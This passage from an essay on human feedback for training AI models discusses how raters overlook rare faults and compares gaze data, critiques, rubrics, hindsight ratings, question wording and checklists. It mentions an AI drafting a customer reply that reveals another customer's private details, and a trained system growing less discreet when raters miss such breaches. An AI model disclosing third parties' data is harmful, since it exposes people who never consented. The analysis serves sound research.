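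Two other proposals for using gaze could work against this aim. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found that gaze contains information about people's preferences and confidence, and suggests giving confident judgements more weight or filtering out uncertain ones. But this could favour a rater who confidently misses a breach over one who half-notices it and hesitates. The second proposal, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), builds on GazeReward, which uses a model to estimate where people would look because eye-tracking data is expensive and unavailable for most preference datasets. Such estimates might improve a reward model, but they can't show that a particular rater missed a particular name.

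Real recordings reduce privacy, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track users without consent. The researchers' method also requires people to look at new replies in every round of training.

Other methods are meant to make raters notice more. A developer can ask raters to criticise each draft in writing before they choose. The criticism should come first because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made. Raters should perhaps criticise one draft before they see the other, since the AI judges in Jeong and colleagues' tests did better when they commented on each reply separately. But writing takes much longer than clicking, and a rater who misses the name still won't criticise it.

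Asking raters to score each attribute separately makes them consider privacy directly, so a good apology can't as easily outweigh a breach. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall impressions affect their judgements of specific errors. Checking for rare faults also produces many false alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 discloses private information, and raters flag 80% of those replies but also 1% of harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged replies would contain a real disclosure, so each flag would need a second check.

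A rubric goes further and breaks the judgement into specific checks, often written for a particular request. For the kettle complaint, it might give two points for explaining the refund, one for apologising and minus five for revealing another customer's details. A person or an AI judge marks each item, and the points are added up. The judge therefore answers specific questions instead of searching for problems in general, and the marks show which problem lowered the score. But the rubric's author has to choose the items and their weights, and anything the author forgets has no effect on the score.

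Finally, a developer can collect hindsight feedback by waiting to ask for ratings until people know what happened after the reply. The customers who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted could have given more informative ratings a day later. However, waiting delays the feedback, and many users won't come back to answer.

Hindsight helps only if the harm reaches the person giving the rating. The kettle customer gets a refund and remains happy with the warm reply, while the disclosure harms Mrs Okafor, who never rates anything. Hindsight also works poorly for rare harms. If naming a customer causes visible trouble one time in 50, 49 out of 50 ratings will still favour the warmer draft. Showing raters a simulated outcome avoids the wait, but the simulation's designer has to include the effect on Mrs Okafor.

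### When the question shapes the answer

Raters may know everything relevant and still answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a grid-based delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. People compared short clips of play, and could judge them by the points scored within the clip or by how close the decisions came to the best possible play. These standards can favor different clips, since a vehicle may collect coins while heading away from the goal.

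The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other.

| Change | People per group | Steering towards points in the clip | Steering towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Could be due to chance |

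In the first experiment, displaying the number changed people's choices even though nobody told them to use it. Developers can't normally display it, because calculating it requires the true reward. Training people is practical, but when they learned a standard in one game and then judged another, training in points still had an effect and training in good decisions did not. The researchers suspect that the harder calculation exhausted people.

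Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives were which path had better immediate outcomes and which reflected better decision-making. But in a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly shifted people towards another.

More consistent answers didn't always produce a better reward. Training people to count points made their choices fit that standard, but a system that learned from those choices did comparatively poorly.

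These experiments show that a developer can change how people weigh what they already know. For example, asking "Which reply would you send in the company's name?" might lead raters to give privacy more weight than asking "Which reply is better?" would, but that would need testing. The experiments don't test whether a better question reminds people of a forgotten aim, because all the players had learned the rules before they compared any clips.

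A question that allows only one answer can also hide raters' doubts. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose raters are asked whether a reply discloses private information, and the reply mentions "a lady at the top of Mill Lane". If raters who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable pick each equally often, two groups can give the same forced answers even though one group has more of these raters than the other.

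| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Forced to choose, say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Group 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In Group 2, twice as many people see a case for calling the phrase a disclosure, which a cautious company would want to know. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced answers reveal the underlying mix only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. A clearly defined "maybe" option would be enough here.

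The researchers tested how the answer format affects the choice of an AI judge, using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced answers, while Mistral Small came seventh. When the models were measured against every answer people would consider reasonable, Mistral Small was best and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with human ones. But nobody had asked people for all their reasonable answers, so the researchers simulated them from existing forced answers under a range of assumptions. The result therefore shows only how much the format could matter.

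Marking several answers may take raters more effort. A developer can limit this by collecting both formats for only a small sample. In these simulations, about 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. The method recovers only doubts that raters already have, so a rater who never noticed the phrase will mark only "no".

### Does every reminder hide something else?

Most of these methods direct raters' attention to particular features, so they may replace one salience bias with another. A checklist, for example, may lead raters to give its items too much weight and pay less attention to everything else.

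The evidence that reminders make people give too much weight to what they mention is mixed. The numbers displayed in the delivery game changed people's choices even without any instruction to use them. But Bond and colleagues' students ticked about the same number of objectives whichever form they had used. Li and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-4's questions had changed people's later judgements. The share who answered "yes" to each test case was similar whether people had talked to GPT-4 or written a paragraph. That comparison could miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, and writing a paragraph may itself influence people.

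There is better evidence that reminders can make people overlook what the reminders leave out. Students who saw four sample objectives missed more of their own, though the matching step may explain much of the difference. In the older fault-tree experiments, people underestimated the probability of causes that weren't shown.

A checklist can still be worth using. Suppose raters notice 30% of breaches without one. With a checklist they notice 90% of the kinds it lists but only 10% of the kinds it doesn't. If a share s of breaches are of the listed kinds, they notice

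0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)

of all breaches, which is more than 30% whenever the list covers over a quarter of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better average isn't enough. In the earlier example of training on fresh comparisons, a fall from 30% to 10% in the share of raters who noticed a disclosure raised the rate of disclosures from 0.2% to 41%. A checklist that omitted privacy could therefore improve the average reply that raters see today and make the trained system much less discreet.

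A rubric's coverage is therefore crucial, but the evidence for this is indirect. It includes the students' incomplete lists and the missing privacy item on InstructGPT's evaluation form. A long rubric can still leave preferences out, since category headings lengthened the students' lists but did not reduce what they missed.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and the same method can estimate how many requirements rubric writers forget. Suppose two people independently write rubrics with 12 and 10 items, and six items appear in both. The second person found half of the first person's items, which suggests that their 10 items are half of a total of 20. The two rubrics contain 16 different items, so about four are missing. But this assumes that every requirement is equally easy to think of. If both writers take the same requirements for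 granted, the estimate will be too low, and this is most likely to happen with background constraints.

Changing the order of the steps can reduce the harm. Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives without help, then try to roughly double the number, and look at a ready-made list only at the end. A developer could likewise ask raters an open question about what is wrong with each draft before showing them the rubric. Objections that match no item would show where the rubric is incomplete.

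A developer can test how each checklist item affects ratings by leaving it off a random half of the forms. If raters penalise a harmless mention of a street more heavily when privacy is on the form, the item is probably making them give privacy too much weight. If they miss more invented facts when privacy is on the form, the item is drawing their attention away from accuracy. The test needs drafts with known faults, so it works only for rules that somebody has already thought of.
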